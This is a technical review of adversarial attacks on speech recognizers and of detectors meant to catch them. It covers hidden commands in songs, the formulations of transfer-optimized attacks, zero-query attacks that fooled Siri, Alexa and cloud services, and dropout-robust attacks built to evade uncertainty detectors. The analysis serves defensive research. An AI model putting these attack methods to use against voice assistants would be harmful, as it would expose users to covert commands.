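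If each digit transfers independently with a probability of 42%, all four will transfer with a probability of 0.42⁴, or about 3%, which is close to the measured rate of 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Words in real speech are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a moderate success rate per word can become practically zero for a sentence.

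Vocabulary size affects transfer because a larger vocabulary gives the second recognizer more possible wrong answers. Part of the measured drop may also be due to chance. An attack that merely pushes the second recognizer to a random wrong answer produces the attacker's target one time in eight with nine digits, but one time in 29 with 30 words. The copies also agreed less often on normal clips with the larger vocabulary, 87% of the time instead of 92%, though the researchers consider this difference too small to explain the whole drop.

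MFCCs discard fine detail in the spectrum. The researchers suggest that this smooths the boundaries between outputs, so two copies share fewer weaknesses. As evidence, they note that without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 rounds of the attack to 57% after 500, as the perturbation became too closely fitted to one copy. The rate stayed constant with MFCCs. This is indirect support at best, and the overall effect of 18 percentage points is modest.

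The result for input type is the hardest to interpret. The researchers cut pictures of handwritten digits into rows, joined the rows into one long list of numbers and fed the list to the speech recognizer as if it were sound. Attacks transferred less often than with audio, so sound does not seem to be the obstacle. However, vertically neighboring pixels end up far apart in the list, and MFCCs were not designed for images, so the experiment may mainly show how a recognizer handles unsuitable input.

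Each experiment changed only one component, so the results do not show how the factors combine, and their effects cannot simply be added together. For example, removing the recurrent network more than doubled transfer in the small recognizer, but wav2letter, a large recognizer without one, still resisted every attack.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues noted that most of the factors that hinder transfer also make recognizers more accurate, and concluded that real systems would probably continue to resist existing optimization attacks. This is a good argument for output type, vocabulary and sequence length, because a general-purpose recognizer has to produce long transcripts with many different words. It is weaker for MFCCs and recurrent networks, because recognizers such as wav2vec 2.0 already used neither by then.

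### The exception of CommanderSong

One optimization attack had already transferred to a commercial system. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, tried their songs, made to fool Kaldi, on two products of the Chinese company iFLYTEK. They uploaded the audio files to iFLYREC, an online transcription service, and played them through loudspeakers to phones running iFLYTEK Input, a voice-typing app. The success rate is the share of the command's words that the system recognized:

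| Command | iFLYREC | iFLYTEK Input |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the door" | 100% | 100% |
| "Good night" | 100% | 100% |
| "Airplane mode on" | 66% | 0% |

The 66% presumably means two words out of three, which would not have switched on airplane mode. None of the songs the researchers tried on DeepSpeech worked. However, they reported fooling Kaldi and DeepSpeech at once using the two-step method that Zeng and colleagues later could not reproduce. In a later comparison, *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023), CommanderSong had an average transfer rate of 0.22 on commercial speech services, higher than the rates of two other white-box attacks.

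Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFLYTEK had built its recognizer by fine-tuning the same public Kaldi model, which means training it further on the company's own data. Fine-tuning may leave the boundaries between outputs largely where they were, so an attack on the original model could still work on the new one. They had no direct evidence about the product, but iFLYTEK had used Kaldi before.

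More recent work supports the general point about fine-tuning, at least for untargeted attacks. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) generated perturbations on public models such as Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and the vulnerability persisted even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The study did not test whether an attacker could also choose the text that the recognizer outputs. Anyone choosing an auxiliary recognizer should still find out which public model it started from, since two products with different names may be built on the same one.

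### Robust perturbations

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2021 survey, Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, including some of CommanderSong's inventors, argue instead that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more than the similarity of the two recognizers. The version of CommanderSong that transferred to iFLYTEK had random noise mixed in during the search so that it would survive being played over the air. A perturbation that works despite such noise cannot rely on tiny details that only one model responds to. On this view, the thousands of examples that Abdullah and colleagues made were too closely fitted to one copy of DeepSpeech.

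To test this, Chen and colleagues combined the Carlini–Wagner method with a noise model and a filter that kept only frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They chose ten everyday commands, used a two-second song clip as the carrier for each, and saved the result every ten rounds, up to 150 versions per command. They then took the versions that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and tried them on other recognizers. For five of the ten commands, at least some versions transferred:

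| Command | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on 0.2.0 | Also on 0.3.0 | Also on Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| "How is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 |
| "Open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| "Open the website" | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| "Turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

The last two rows support their argument best. Those attacks never worked on later versions of the recognizer they were made on, but they often worked on a commercial system whose design the researchers didn't know. This is a problem for anyone who picks auxiliary recognizers by how different they look. A newer DeepSpeech, for example, would have been a much better auxiliary than Microsoft's service against "turn off the light".

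In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used an improved form of CommanderSong to make adversarial examples on Kaldi for "open YouTube" and "navigate to my house". The examples for both commands fooled Google's and Microsoft's services.

These results are less decisive than they appear in the table. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or Microsoft's five. A comparison detector normally uses only the top transcript, so it might still have caught some of these attacks. The versions of each command also came from a single song clip, so "five commands out of ten" is a fairer summary than the hundreds of individual successes. The perturbations were also loud, with 6% to 41% of the music's power.

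Loudness alone probably does not explain the success, since Abdullah and colleagues also tried louder perturbations and none transferred. But the two studies also differed in other ways, including whether they hid commands in music or speech and how they counted a success. A direct test of the argument would compare otherwise identical examples made with and without the added noise.

Robust perturbations may transfer because they are closer to real speech. Chen and colleagues examined how DeepSpeech spread the letters of "weather" over time. In examples built on one- or two-second clips, the timing was closer to that of a synthetic voice saying the word than in examples built on four-second clips. In extreme cases, a recognizer can detect "weather" in about 120 milliseconds of sound, far too short for anyone to say it. Another recognizer is unlikely to transcribe that sound as "weather",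 but several might do so if the timing were roughly right.

CommanderSong also suggests that attackers must trade stealth for transfer. As Yuan and colleagues increased the noise in the search, the result became more like a recording of the spoken command. When they used silence instead of a song, listeners could easily hear the command. But music can hide much of it. In a survey of 204 people, listeners reported something abnormal in about two-thirds of their responses to the over-the-air songs, often blaming the loudspeaker, but nobody identified any words of the hidden commands.

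### What a detector can infer from these failures

The two surveys disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Abdullah and colleagues measured how often attacks transfer when they aren't designed to. The Carlini–Wagner attack is optimized against only one recognizer, so any success on a second would be accidental. Chen and colleagues showed that attackers can sometimes improve transfer by aiming for robustness and accepting more noise. In 2021, a designer could reasonably conclude that comparing transcripts would catch attacks made with published code against DeepSpeech and similar recognizers, but the experiments gave no comparable assurance about attacks designed to transfer.

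They also covered a particular generation of recognizers, mostly recurrent networks trained from scratch on transcribed speech. Olivier and colleagues later got targeted attacks to transfer between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, and suggest that this pretraining teaches different models many of the same features. The 0% rate therefore describes older recognizers and the attacks of their time. Anyone who builds a comparison detector now would have to measure transfer again on the recognizers they plan to use, with attacks optimized to transfer, and repeat the test whenever they replace a recognizer.

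## Targeted attacks that transfer between recognizers with shared pretraining

Targeted attacks transfer more easily between recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, such as wav2vec 2.0. In 2022, Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on wav2vec 2.0 models and found that other wav2vec 2.0 models also transcribed some of the attacker's words. Between two versions fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the word error rate against the attacker's text was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other (0% would be a perfect attack). Examples made on a larger, separately pretrained version had an error rate of 63% on a smaller one. Examples made on the smaller version had a rate of 91% on the larger one, so very little transferred in that direction.

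This was partial success with an attack that nobody had designed to transfer. Olivier and colleagues then built one for that purpose.

### An attack designed to transfer

The new attack keeps the basic idea of Carlini and Wagner but optimizes against two proxy models at once. With x as the original recording, δ as the perturbation and t as the attacker's text, it solves

minimize ℓ₁(x + δ, t) + ℓ₂(x + δ, t) + c · ‖δ‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every audio sample i

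Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the CTC losses of the two proxies, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both were pretrained on the same 60,000 hours of Libri-Light audiobooks, but with different tasks. Wav2vec 2.0 learns to pick the true hidden fragment out from false ones, while HuBERT learns to predict which cluster of similar sounds the hidden fragment belongs to. A perturbation that works on both models is less likely to depend on features specific to one of them.

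Olivier and colleagues made three further changes to keep the perturbation from fitting the proxies too closely:

- The limit ε stays fixed. Carlini and Wagner lower the limit until the attack only just works, and such a perturbation probably has little margin for a recognizer that draws its boundaries elsewhere.
- A third model, Data2Vec Base, decides which version to keep. The search runs for 10,000 steps, and the attacker saves the perturbation with the lowest loss on this model, whose gradients the search never uses.
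- Dropout stays on during the search, so each step switches off a random set of neurons in the proxies, typically one in ten. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different networks. Without dropout, the loss on the proxy fell faster but the attack no longer transferred.

The attacks used 85 sentences of three to seven seconds from LibriSpeech. The target for each was the sentence closest in length from a list of 13, which included "He had hardly the strength to stammer". The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB, so the perturbation had about a thousandth of the power of the speech.

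They then played the same 85 recordings to twelve recognizers that had no part in the search. Targeted success in the table is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's text, with a minimum of zero:

| Recognizer | Speech used in pretraining | Word error rate on normal speech | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 1.8% | 81% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 1.9% | 66% |
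| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | LibriSpeech | 2.6% | 56% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | LibriSpeech | 3.4% | 54% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 2.3% | 51% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 3.5% | 50% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light, VoxPopuli, GigaSpeech | 2.9% | 22% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 7.7% | 20% |
| M-CTC Large | None | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| Speech2Text | None | 3.5% | 7.3% |
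| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | None | 2.9% | 5.9% |

Success rates on the proxies themselves were 88% and 87%, so HuBERT XLarge was almost as vulnerable as a model whose weights the attacker had. These rates are measured by word rather than by whole sentence, so 50% means that roughly half of the attacker's words came out right. That may not be enough to trigger a command, but it can easily make two transcripts look alike.

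Under attack, the four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining got 63% to 91% of the words wrong, but they rarely wrote the attacker's words instead. When the researchers strengthened the attack by raising the noise to 22 dB, targeted success rose by about ten percentage points on the typical pretrained recognizer and reached 95.5% on HuBERT XLarge, but it fell to between 1% and 4% on the other four.

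The two results near 20% suggest that different pretraining data offers some protection, but two models are not much evidence. WavLM's pretraining data included Libri-Light, so it overlapped with the proxies' data. Its pretraining also involved removing noise from speech, which might help it resist perturbations. Of the eight pretrained recognizers, only the Common Voice model had entirely different pretraining data.

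Many of the pretrained recognizers in the test used a language model, which improves accuracy on normal speech by steering the decoder toward likely word sequences. Using one also raised targeted success by 8 to 17 points, because the attacker's text was good English and the language model corrected small mistakes in its transcription.

### Isolating the effect of pretraining

The eight pretrained recognizers also have nearly the same architecture as the proxies, while the other four do not. To separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of audio, on 960 hours, or not at all.

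The models without pretraining were less accurate, with word error rates of 9.1% and 11.3% on normal speech, and this alone might have affected transfer. The researchers therefore added a pretrained model that they had made less accurate by fine-tuning it on only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its error rate was 11.1%, almost the same as that of the weaker model without pretraining.

They used a simpler attack here, with one proxy and 1,000 steps, and measured success by characters because it often got no whole words right. Two unrelated sentences match by about 15% to 20% on this measure, so only higher figures indicate that an attack partly worked:

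| Recognizer attacked | Proxy: Large, 60,000 hours of pretraining | Proxy: Large, 960 hours | Proxy: Base, none | Proxy: Large, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, pretrained, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 45% | 47% | 3% | 3% |
| Base, pretrained, fine-tuned on 10 hours | 43% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Base, no pretraining | 7% | 11% | – | 19% |
| Large, no pretraining | 8% | 11% | 23% | – |

The recognizers in the second and third rows have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy, but only the pretrained one was vulnerable. Attacks also failed when the proxy lacked pretraining, so both the proxy and the target had to be pretrained. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for transfer in this family of models.

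Pretraining alone was not enough for transfer. The handicapped model was a poor proxy, with a success rate of 13% or less on the two large pretrained models. HuBERT Large was the best single proxy. Its examples produced 39% of the attacker's words on wav2vec 2.0 Large, which was pretrained on the same data as HuBERT, but none on the Common Voice model. The full attack, with two proxies and a third as the stopping rule, achieved 20% on the Common Voice model. Transfer therefore depends on the attacker's effort, and a low rate with a simple attack is weak evidence of safety.

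### The feature-overlap hypothesis

Olivier and colleagues attribute these results to the features that recognizers learn, building on a 2019 argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues about image classifiers. A classifier learns many patterns that help it predict the answer correctly but that a tiny change to the input can disturb. If two models learn the same fragile pattern, a perturbation that exploits it in one will also work on the other.

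Speech contains far more information than a recognizer needs. People can transcribe a sentence even after a filter has removed most of its frequencies, so two recognizers trained only to transcribe may rely on quite different parts of the signal. Self-supervised pretraining is more demanding because the network has to predict the hidden sound itself. Learning almost every regularity in speech helps with this, and two networks that do so should share many features.

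The hypothesis also explains why the length of the target text matters. To produce a whole sentence of the attacker's choice, a perturbation has to exploit many features at once, and it transfers only if the second recognizer shares nearly all of them. An attack with a looser goal needs fewer shared features. The researchers tested this prediction in two small experiments.

One study used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which targeted attacks normally transfer fairly well. The attacker chose the top k answers in order, rather than only the top one. With k = 3, for instance, the goal might be to have a picture of an airplane classified as a car first, a bird second and a frog third. The researchers made the examples on the network ResNet18 and tested them on ResNet50. With k = 1, more than 30% transferred. As k grew, the share of positions that matched the attacker's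 choice fell toward 10% on ResNet50, the level of random guessing, but stayed above 95% on ResNet18.

In the other experiment, the attack only had to add "But" to the correct transcript. The five small recognizers were identical except for their random seeds. Transfer rates for the 20 possible pairs ranged from 11% to 28% and averaged 18%. The rate for full-sentence attacks between copies of DeepSpeech was zero.

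Both results fit the prediction, but neither is a clean test. An image classifier's ranking of the less likely classes can depend on very small differences in probability, so it could easily change on a second network even if the two networks shared most of their features. The comparison for "But" comes from a different recognizer, because the researchers did not run full-sentence attacks on their five small recognizers.

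More importantly, the experiments test only the claim that precise targets are harder to transfer. They don't test whether pretraining makes recognizers share more features, which would explain the main result. Olivier and colleagues say this would be difficult to measure directly and offer only a general argument for it. The link between pretraining and transfer is much better supported than this explanation of it.

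Some later attacks exploit representations that many recognizers might share. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to existing attacks on DeepSpeech2. The term rewards similarity to a recording of the target text, measured in a layer of a pretrained speech model. Lower layers, which represent basic properties of the sound, worked better than higher ones. The term raised the share of Carlini–Wagner examples that also garbled transcripts from 29.5% to 60% on Whisper large-v3 and from 26% to 62% on the iFLYTEK service.

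These examples were noisy: the perturbation had about an eighth of the power of the speech. The researchers counted an attack as successful if more than half of the characters differed from the correct transcript, whatever the recognizer wrote instead. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed AudioShield to protect phone calls from automatic surveillance. They trained its perturbation toward a chosen text but scored it in the same way, as an untargeted attack. It succeeded more than 75% of the time on four commercial services and three other recognizers. These results matter for privacy and for the reliability of transcripts, but they don't show that two recognizers would agree on the attacker's text.

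### Zero-query attacks on commercial recognizers

A zero-query attacker sends nothing to the target recognizer while preparing the attack, so the attack must rely on transfer. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, ZQ-Attack, which hides complete commands in songs, and tests it against MVP-EARS, a comparison detector.

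ZQ-Attack starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command. The attacker mixes this voice into a song and searches for the position where it can be quietest while four proxy models still transcribe the command. Two of the proxies are convolutional networks and two are Conformers, a type of Transformer. None is a wav2vec-style model with self-supervised pretraining.

The quiet voice is only the starting point. In each round, the attacker puts the proxies in random order and improves the perturbation on each in turn, taking account of the versions from the proxies before it. Added random noise keeps the result from being too fragile, and a limit proportional to the song's own loudness at each instant helps to hide it. The loss on each proxy is

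L = ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₁ · ‖δ/x‖ + c₂ · ‖M(x + δ) − M(v)‖

where x is the song, v is the spoken command and M computes MFCCs, the fixed features of older recognizers. The second term penalizes noise in quiet passages, and the third keeps the sound close to real speech. Whenever all four proxies transcribe the command, the attacker saves that version.

Fang and colleagues tried ten commands, such as "open the door", and required an exact transcript:

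| Systems attacked | Commands that succeeded | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Speech services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI | 10 of 10 on each | 21.9 dB |
| 16 open-source recognizers, including four sizes of Whisper | 10 of 10 on each | 19.7 dB |
| Siri and Alexa, through a loudspeaker | 10 of 10 on each | 15.8 dB |

The Carlini–Wagner attack never succeeded against the four online services. TransAudio, an earlier zero-query attack, could only change individual words and succeeded about 30% of the time.

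The researchers tested the attack against MVP-EARS with two, three and four recognizers. All ten commands succeeded on all four services each time. Zeng and colleagues had not expected such an attack in the foreseeable future, but this one appeared about five years after they introduced their detector, MVP-EARS.

The test has important gaps. Fang and colleagues don't name the auxiliary recognizers, and they report neither the similarity threshold nor a false positive rate. They also counted a command as successful if at least one of its saved versions worked. On the open-source recognizers, a single version transferred 65% of the time on average. If successes on different recognizers were independent, one recording would fool all four recognizers (the target and three auxiliaries) about 18% of the time (0.65⁴). The real figure is probably higher, because a clearer version should do better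 on every recognizer. Still, an attacker who cannot query the system doesn't know which version will work, and each failed attempt might raise an alarm.

The perturbation begins as a real voice speaking the command, and some listeners could still hear it. When 38 people listened through loudspeakers, they reported background speech in 15% of cases and could identify 4% of the commands after hearing them twice. Through headphones, the figures were 46% and 23%. The recognizers may therefore be partly picking out faint speech, as they are designed to do. With only one proxy, the attack still succeeded for 81% of the commands on average, though with a louder perturbation. This suggests that the quiet voice accounts for much of the transfer, although the experiment with fewer proxies did not test the attack without the voice.

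A comparison detector is badly suited to recordings that transfer between recognizers. It flags audio when recognizers disagree with each other, but on these recordings they agree with each other and disagree with most human listeners.

More accurate recognizers also transcribed the hidden commands more often, both among Whisper models and among the others. Fang and colleagues suggest that better recognizers extract subtle cues more effectively. This makes auxiliaries hard to choose, because weak ones cause false alarms, as Kaldi did in MVP-EARS, and strong ones are more likely to transcribe the attacker's command.

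### Descendants of a public model

Many organizations fine-tune a public recognizer and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations made on the public base model, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, also work against the private fine-tuned model. Their base models were two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B, a large model that also uses CTC.

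Their defense, TransferBreaker, changes the fine-tuning. Ordinary adversarial training computes new attacks against the model as it learns and teaches it to transcribe them correctly. TransferBreaker computes half of its attacks against the unchanged base model, since this is the one the attacker has. The other half combine gradients from the base model and the model in training, to prepare for attackers who build their own copy of the defended recognizer. The training minimizes

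ℓ(x, y) + 4 · ℓ(x + δ, y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² / d

where y is the correct transcript, h is the output of the recognizer's encoder, h₀ is the output of the base model's encoder and d is the number of values in each. The last term pulls the internal representation of an attacked recording toward that of the normal one.

The defense lowered the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training, but raised the error rate on normal speech from 16.4% to 18.9%. It protected less well against attackers who knew the method and trained their own defended model as a proxy. In Polish and Portuguese, these attackers raised the error rate to 43.1% on average, only slightly below the 45.0% for ordinary adversarial training.

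Nafez and colleagues give two reasons for studying untargeted attacks. First, garbled transcripts can help someone evade keyword searches, content moderation or audit logs. Second, a targeted attack must not only change the transcript but also produce the one the attacker chose, so a recognizer that always kept the correct transcript would be safe from both kinds. This logic is sound, but TransferBreaker does not guarantee correct transcripts, and the researchers did not test it on targeted attacks. A recognizer that still gets more than a quarter of the words wrong could in principle make the errors an attacker wants.

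The study also describes how the recognizers fail. Whisper predicts each word partly from the previous ones, so when the sound becomes unclear it may repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one Portuguese example, it transcribed a sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. CTC models drop or replace letters and break words into fragments, but these errors stay near the disturbed part of the recording.

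### What this means for choosing an auxiliary

These failures should help a detector that compares transcripts. If an untargeted attack makes Whisper output a made-up sentence and wav2vec 2.0 output fragments, the two transcripts will differ widely. A targeted attack that transfers makes both recognizers output the attacker's text, which removes the disagreement the detector relies on. This is an inference from how the recognizers behave, because no study here compares the two kinds of attack in a detector.

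If the target and auxiliary recognizers both descend from Whisper, an attack that only aims to garble the speech may still make them agree by accident. Given unclear audio, both might output the same stock phrase, such as a subtitle credit. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to pair two descendants of one model.

The results of Olivier and colleagues suggest the same for targeted attacks. Suppose the target is one of their proxies and the operator can choose between two auxiliaries, Wav2vec 2.0 Large, pretrained on LibriSpeech, and the SpeechBrain Transformer. Both have a word error rate of 2.3% on normal speech, but under attack the first transcribed about 51% of the attacker's words and the second 6.5%. The Transformer should therefore expose many more attacks, with no obvious increase in false alarms on clearly read speech. This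 too is an inference, since the researchers measured transfer and did not run a detector.

A second recognizer's training history seems to matter more than its brand or size when it is used to check the target. That history includes whether it had self-supervised pretraining, on which data, and which public model its builders started from. HuBERT XLarge is more than three times as large as either proxy, and Data2Vec comes from a different pretraining method, yet both output most of the words the attacker chose. A recognizer built from the same base model as the target is probably the worst choice.

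Evidence on pairing wav2vec 2.0 with Whisper is mixed and comes only from untargeted attacks. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, most conventional attacks made on Whisper had little effect on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, but the paper's new attack raised their error rates to about 40%. It alters the features that WavLM extracts from the speech and turns them back into sound, rather than adding noise to the waveform. WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 all have self-supervised pretraining, so shared features may have helped here too. It is still an open question whether a targeted attack using this technique could transfer between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0.

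ZQ-Attack's commands transferred to Whisper from proxies with different architectures and training data, so there is a limit to how much any choice of auxiliary can help. An auxiliary with a different training history makes it harder to hide a faint perturbation that only related models respond to, but it offers little protection against a command that is faintly audible in the recording. It also cannot help much if the attacker has the weights of every recognizer and optimizes against all of them together.

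An auxiliary recognizer fine-tuned with TransferBreaker might be useful even if it shares a base model with the target. If it transcribes most of the original speech correctly while the target is fooled, the two will disagree. This would need testing on targeted attacks. An operator could start with little effort by running the 85 adversarial recordings published by Olivier and colleagues through a proposed pair of recognizers to see whether this known attack fools both. A pair that passes would still need testing with new examples optimized on models closely related to both recognizers.

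## Measuring uncertainty by transcribing the same audio repeatedly with dropout

An uncertainty detector can work with a single recognizer. One kind uses dropout, which switches off a random set of the network's neurons. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one neuron. The detector leaves it on, transcribes the same recording many times, and measures how much the transcripts differ. The attacker's text should change more than a normal transcript does, as it did under faint random noise in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

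### From pictures to text

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used dropout to detect attacks on image classifiers. They ran each picture through the network 50 times with dropout on, which gave 50 lists of class probabilities, y₁ to y₅₀. With ȳ as the average of these lists, the uncertainty is their variance:

U(x) = (‖y₁ − ȳ‖² + … + ‖y₅₀ − ȳ‖²) / 50

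The measure's theoretical basis is work that treats dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. The intuition is that an attacked image differs from anything in the training data, so the network's outputs for it are less stable.

Most attacks raised the uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner's image attack did so for 98.5% of handwritten digits and 92.9% of small color photographs. But another attack, which kept changing each picture long after the classifier first got it wrong, raised the uncertainty for only 4% of the photographs. An attacker can do this without knowing about the detector. To catch such pictures, Feinman and colleagues added a second measure of how close the network's internal representation of a picture is to those of training pictures in the same class. Together, the two measures had an AUROC of 0.93 on digits and 0.86 on photographs.

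Variance is easy to compute for an image classifier because every run returns the same number of probabilities. The size of a CTC recognizer's output table depends on the length of the recording. As their baseline, Jayashankar and colleagues extended Feinman's method directly: they flattened the table into a single list of numbers, computed the variance, and divided it by the length of the input. This does not work for an encoder-decoder recognizer such as Whisper, because it may produce a different number of tokens in each run. Finished transcripts also vary in length, and words such as "open" and "oven" cannot be averaged.

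### Distances to the medoid

The main method of Jayashankar and colleagues uses only the final transcripts. It transcribes the recording 50 times with dropout on and measures the edit distance between each pair of transcripts, which is the fewest character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. In place of an average, it uses the medoid, the transcript with the smallest total distance to all the others.

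Suppose, for example, that five runs on an attacked recording of one word give "open", "oven", "pen", "even" and "hope". The edit distances are:

| | open | oven | pen | even | hope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| oven | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| pen | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| even | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| hope | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

"Open" has the lowest total distance, so it is the medoid. The next step is to build a histogram of the transcripts' distances to the medoid. Here, one transcript is at distance 0 (the medoid itself), two are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2. If a normal recording gives "stop" four times and "top" once, the medoid is "stop", with four transcripts at distance 0 and one at distance 1.

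The detector then reduces each histogram to its first four moments. The k-th moment is the average of the distances after raising each to the power k:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked recording | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Normal recording | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first moment is the mean distance, and the higher moments give increasing weight to transcripts far from the medoid. A linear SVM uses the four numbers to classify the recording as normal or adversarial. Because the detector uses only the transcripts, it can work with any recognizer that can run with dropout, and it captures the effect of a language model in the decoder.

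### Tests on DeepSpeech

Jayashankar and colleagues took 500 clips from Common Voice, each about five seconds long, and used each attack to make an adversarial version of every clip. The target text was always "okay google unlock phone and delete files". They used 70% of the clips for training and the rest for testing.

The dropout rate is the share of neurons that dropout switches off on average, and DeepSpeech's default rate in training is 0.05. When the detector used the same rate, it was only 76.7% accurate on the plain Carlini–Wagner attack. At rates of 0.04 or less, the histograms for normal and attacked recordings were almost the same, so the attack evidently survives a little dropout. At 0.1, accuracy rose to 96.5%, and the researchers used this rate in all further tests. The table compares the text-based detector with the simplest version based on output probabilities, which flags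 a recording if the variance is above a threshold:

| Attack | Accuracy using text distances | Accuracy using probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Carlini–Wagner | 96.5% | 83.3% |
| Dropout-robust | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Denoising-robust | 88.5% | 75.5% |
| Psychoacoustic | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Plain, hidden in urban sounds | 93.9% | 90.4% |

The psychoacoustic attack is Qin and colleagues' two-stage method, adapted to DeepSpeech. For the last row, the researchers hid the command in recordings of construction work, car horns and rustling leaves. These recordings needed a separately trained classifier, because DeepSpeech's transcripts of ordinary noise also vary from run to run. For the other rows, they trained the classifier on dropout-robust attacks, which they expected to be the hardest to detect. The high accuracy on plain and psychoacoustic attacks is therefore good evidence that the detector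 also works on attacks it was not trained on.

Text distances worked better than probabilities on every attack, though by only one percentage point on the psychoacoustic one. Using more moments did not help with probabilities. An SVM trained on four moments of the probability-based distances was only 53.3% accurate on the denoising-robust attack, barely better than guessing. With text distances, a threshold on the second moment alone did as well as the SVM on the plain and psychoacoustic attacks. On the dropout-robust attack, the threshold was 81.0% accurate and the SVM 88.5%. In a preliminary comparison, a detector that used entropy was 90.5% accurate on the plain attack and 88.0% on the dropout-robust one.

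It is hard to judge the false alarm rate from accuracy alone. If the errors fall equally on normal and attacked recordings, an accuracy of 88.5% means a false positive rate of 11.5%, or about 115,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million recordings. A stricter threshold would reduce this number but miss more attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner recommended that studies report at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Jayashankar and colleagues report only accuracy and the AUROC, which was 0.92 on the plain attack and 0.95 on the dropout-robust one. By AUROC, the plain attack was harder to detect. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because an accuracy of 96.5% on equal numbers of normal and attacked recordings implies an AUROC of at least 0.93, not 0.92. The researchers may have used different test sets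 or scores for the two measures.

In smaller tests, the detector caught psychoacoustic attacks on 20 longer LibriSpeech recordings without error, and a version trained on plain attacks caught all the published examples of a universal perturbation. A universal perturbation is a single sound that garbles the transcript of almost any recording it is added to.

These tests leave some doubt about how well the detector works on recordings of other lengths. It counts character edits without dividing by the length of the transcript, so a long normal sentence can vary more than a short one. Twenty long recordings are too few to show how many false alarms this would cause. The attacker's text was also always seven words long, and a two-word command might produce a narrower histogram.

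### Attacks that allow for dropout

An attacker who knows about the detector can leave dropout on while searching for the perturbation. The dropout-robust attack of Jayashankar and colleagues solves

minimize ℓ(x + δ, t) + β · ℓₚ(x + δ, t)

with the same kind of loudness limit as the plain attack. Here ℓ is the CTC loss for the attacker's text with dropout off, and ℓₚ is the same loss with dropout on at rate p, in every layer except the recurrent one. The researchers gave both terms equal weight (β = 1). The attack is meant to produce the chosen text both in normal use and in the detector's 50 runs.

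The denoising-robust attack has the same form, but its second term is the loss after spectral subtraction, which estimates the background noise at each frequency and removes it. The researchers added this attack because denoising often removed the plain perturbation completely and so would be a simple defense by itself. The new examples withstood spectral subtraction and were fairly robust to a different denoising method. When the researchers tried to make an attack withstand both denoising and dropout, the search did not converge in a reasonable time.

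The dropout-robust attack also produced the target text far less often as the attacker's dropout rate p rose above 0.05, and the attack became nearly impossible at 0.1, though the researchers don't give success rates. Because of this drop, they ran the detector at 0.1 and built the attacks at 0.05. The 88.5% accuracy therefore applies to an attacker who prepared for half as much dropout as the detector used. This is a reasonable test if no attack can work at 0.1, but it greatly overstates the detector's strength if a better search could find an attack that does.

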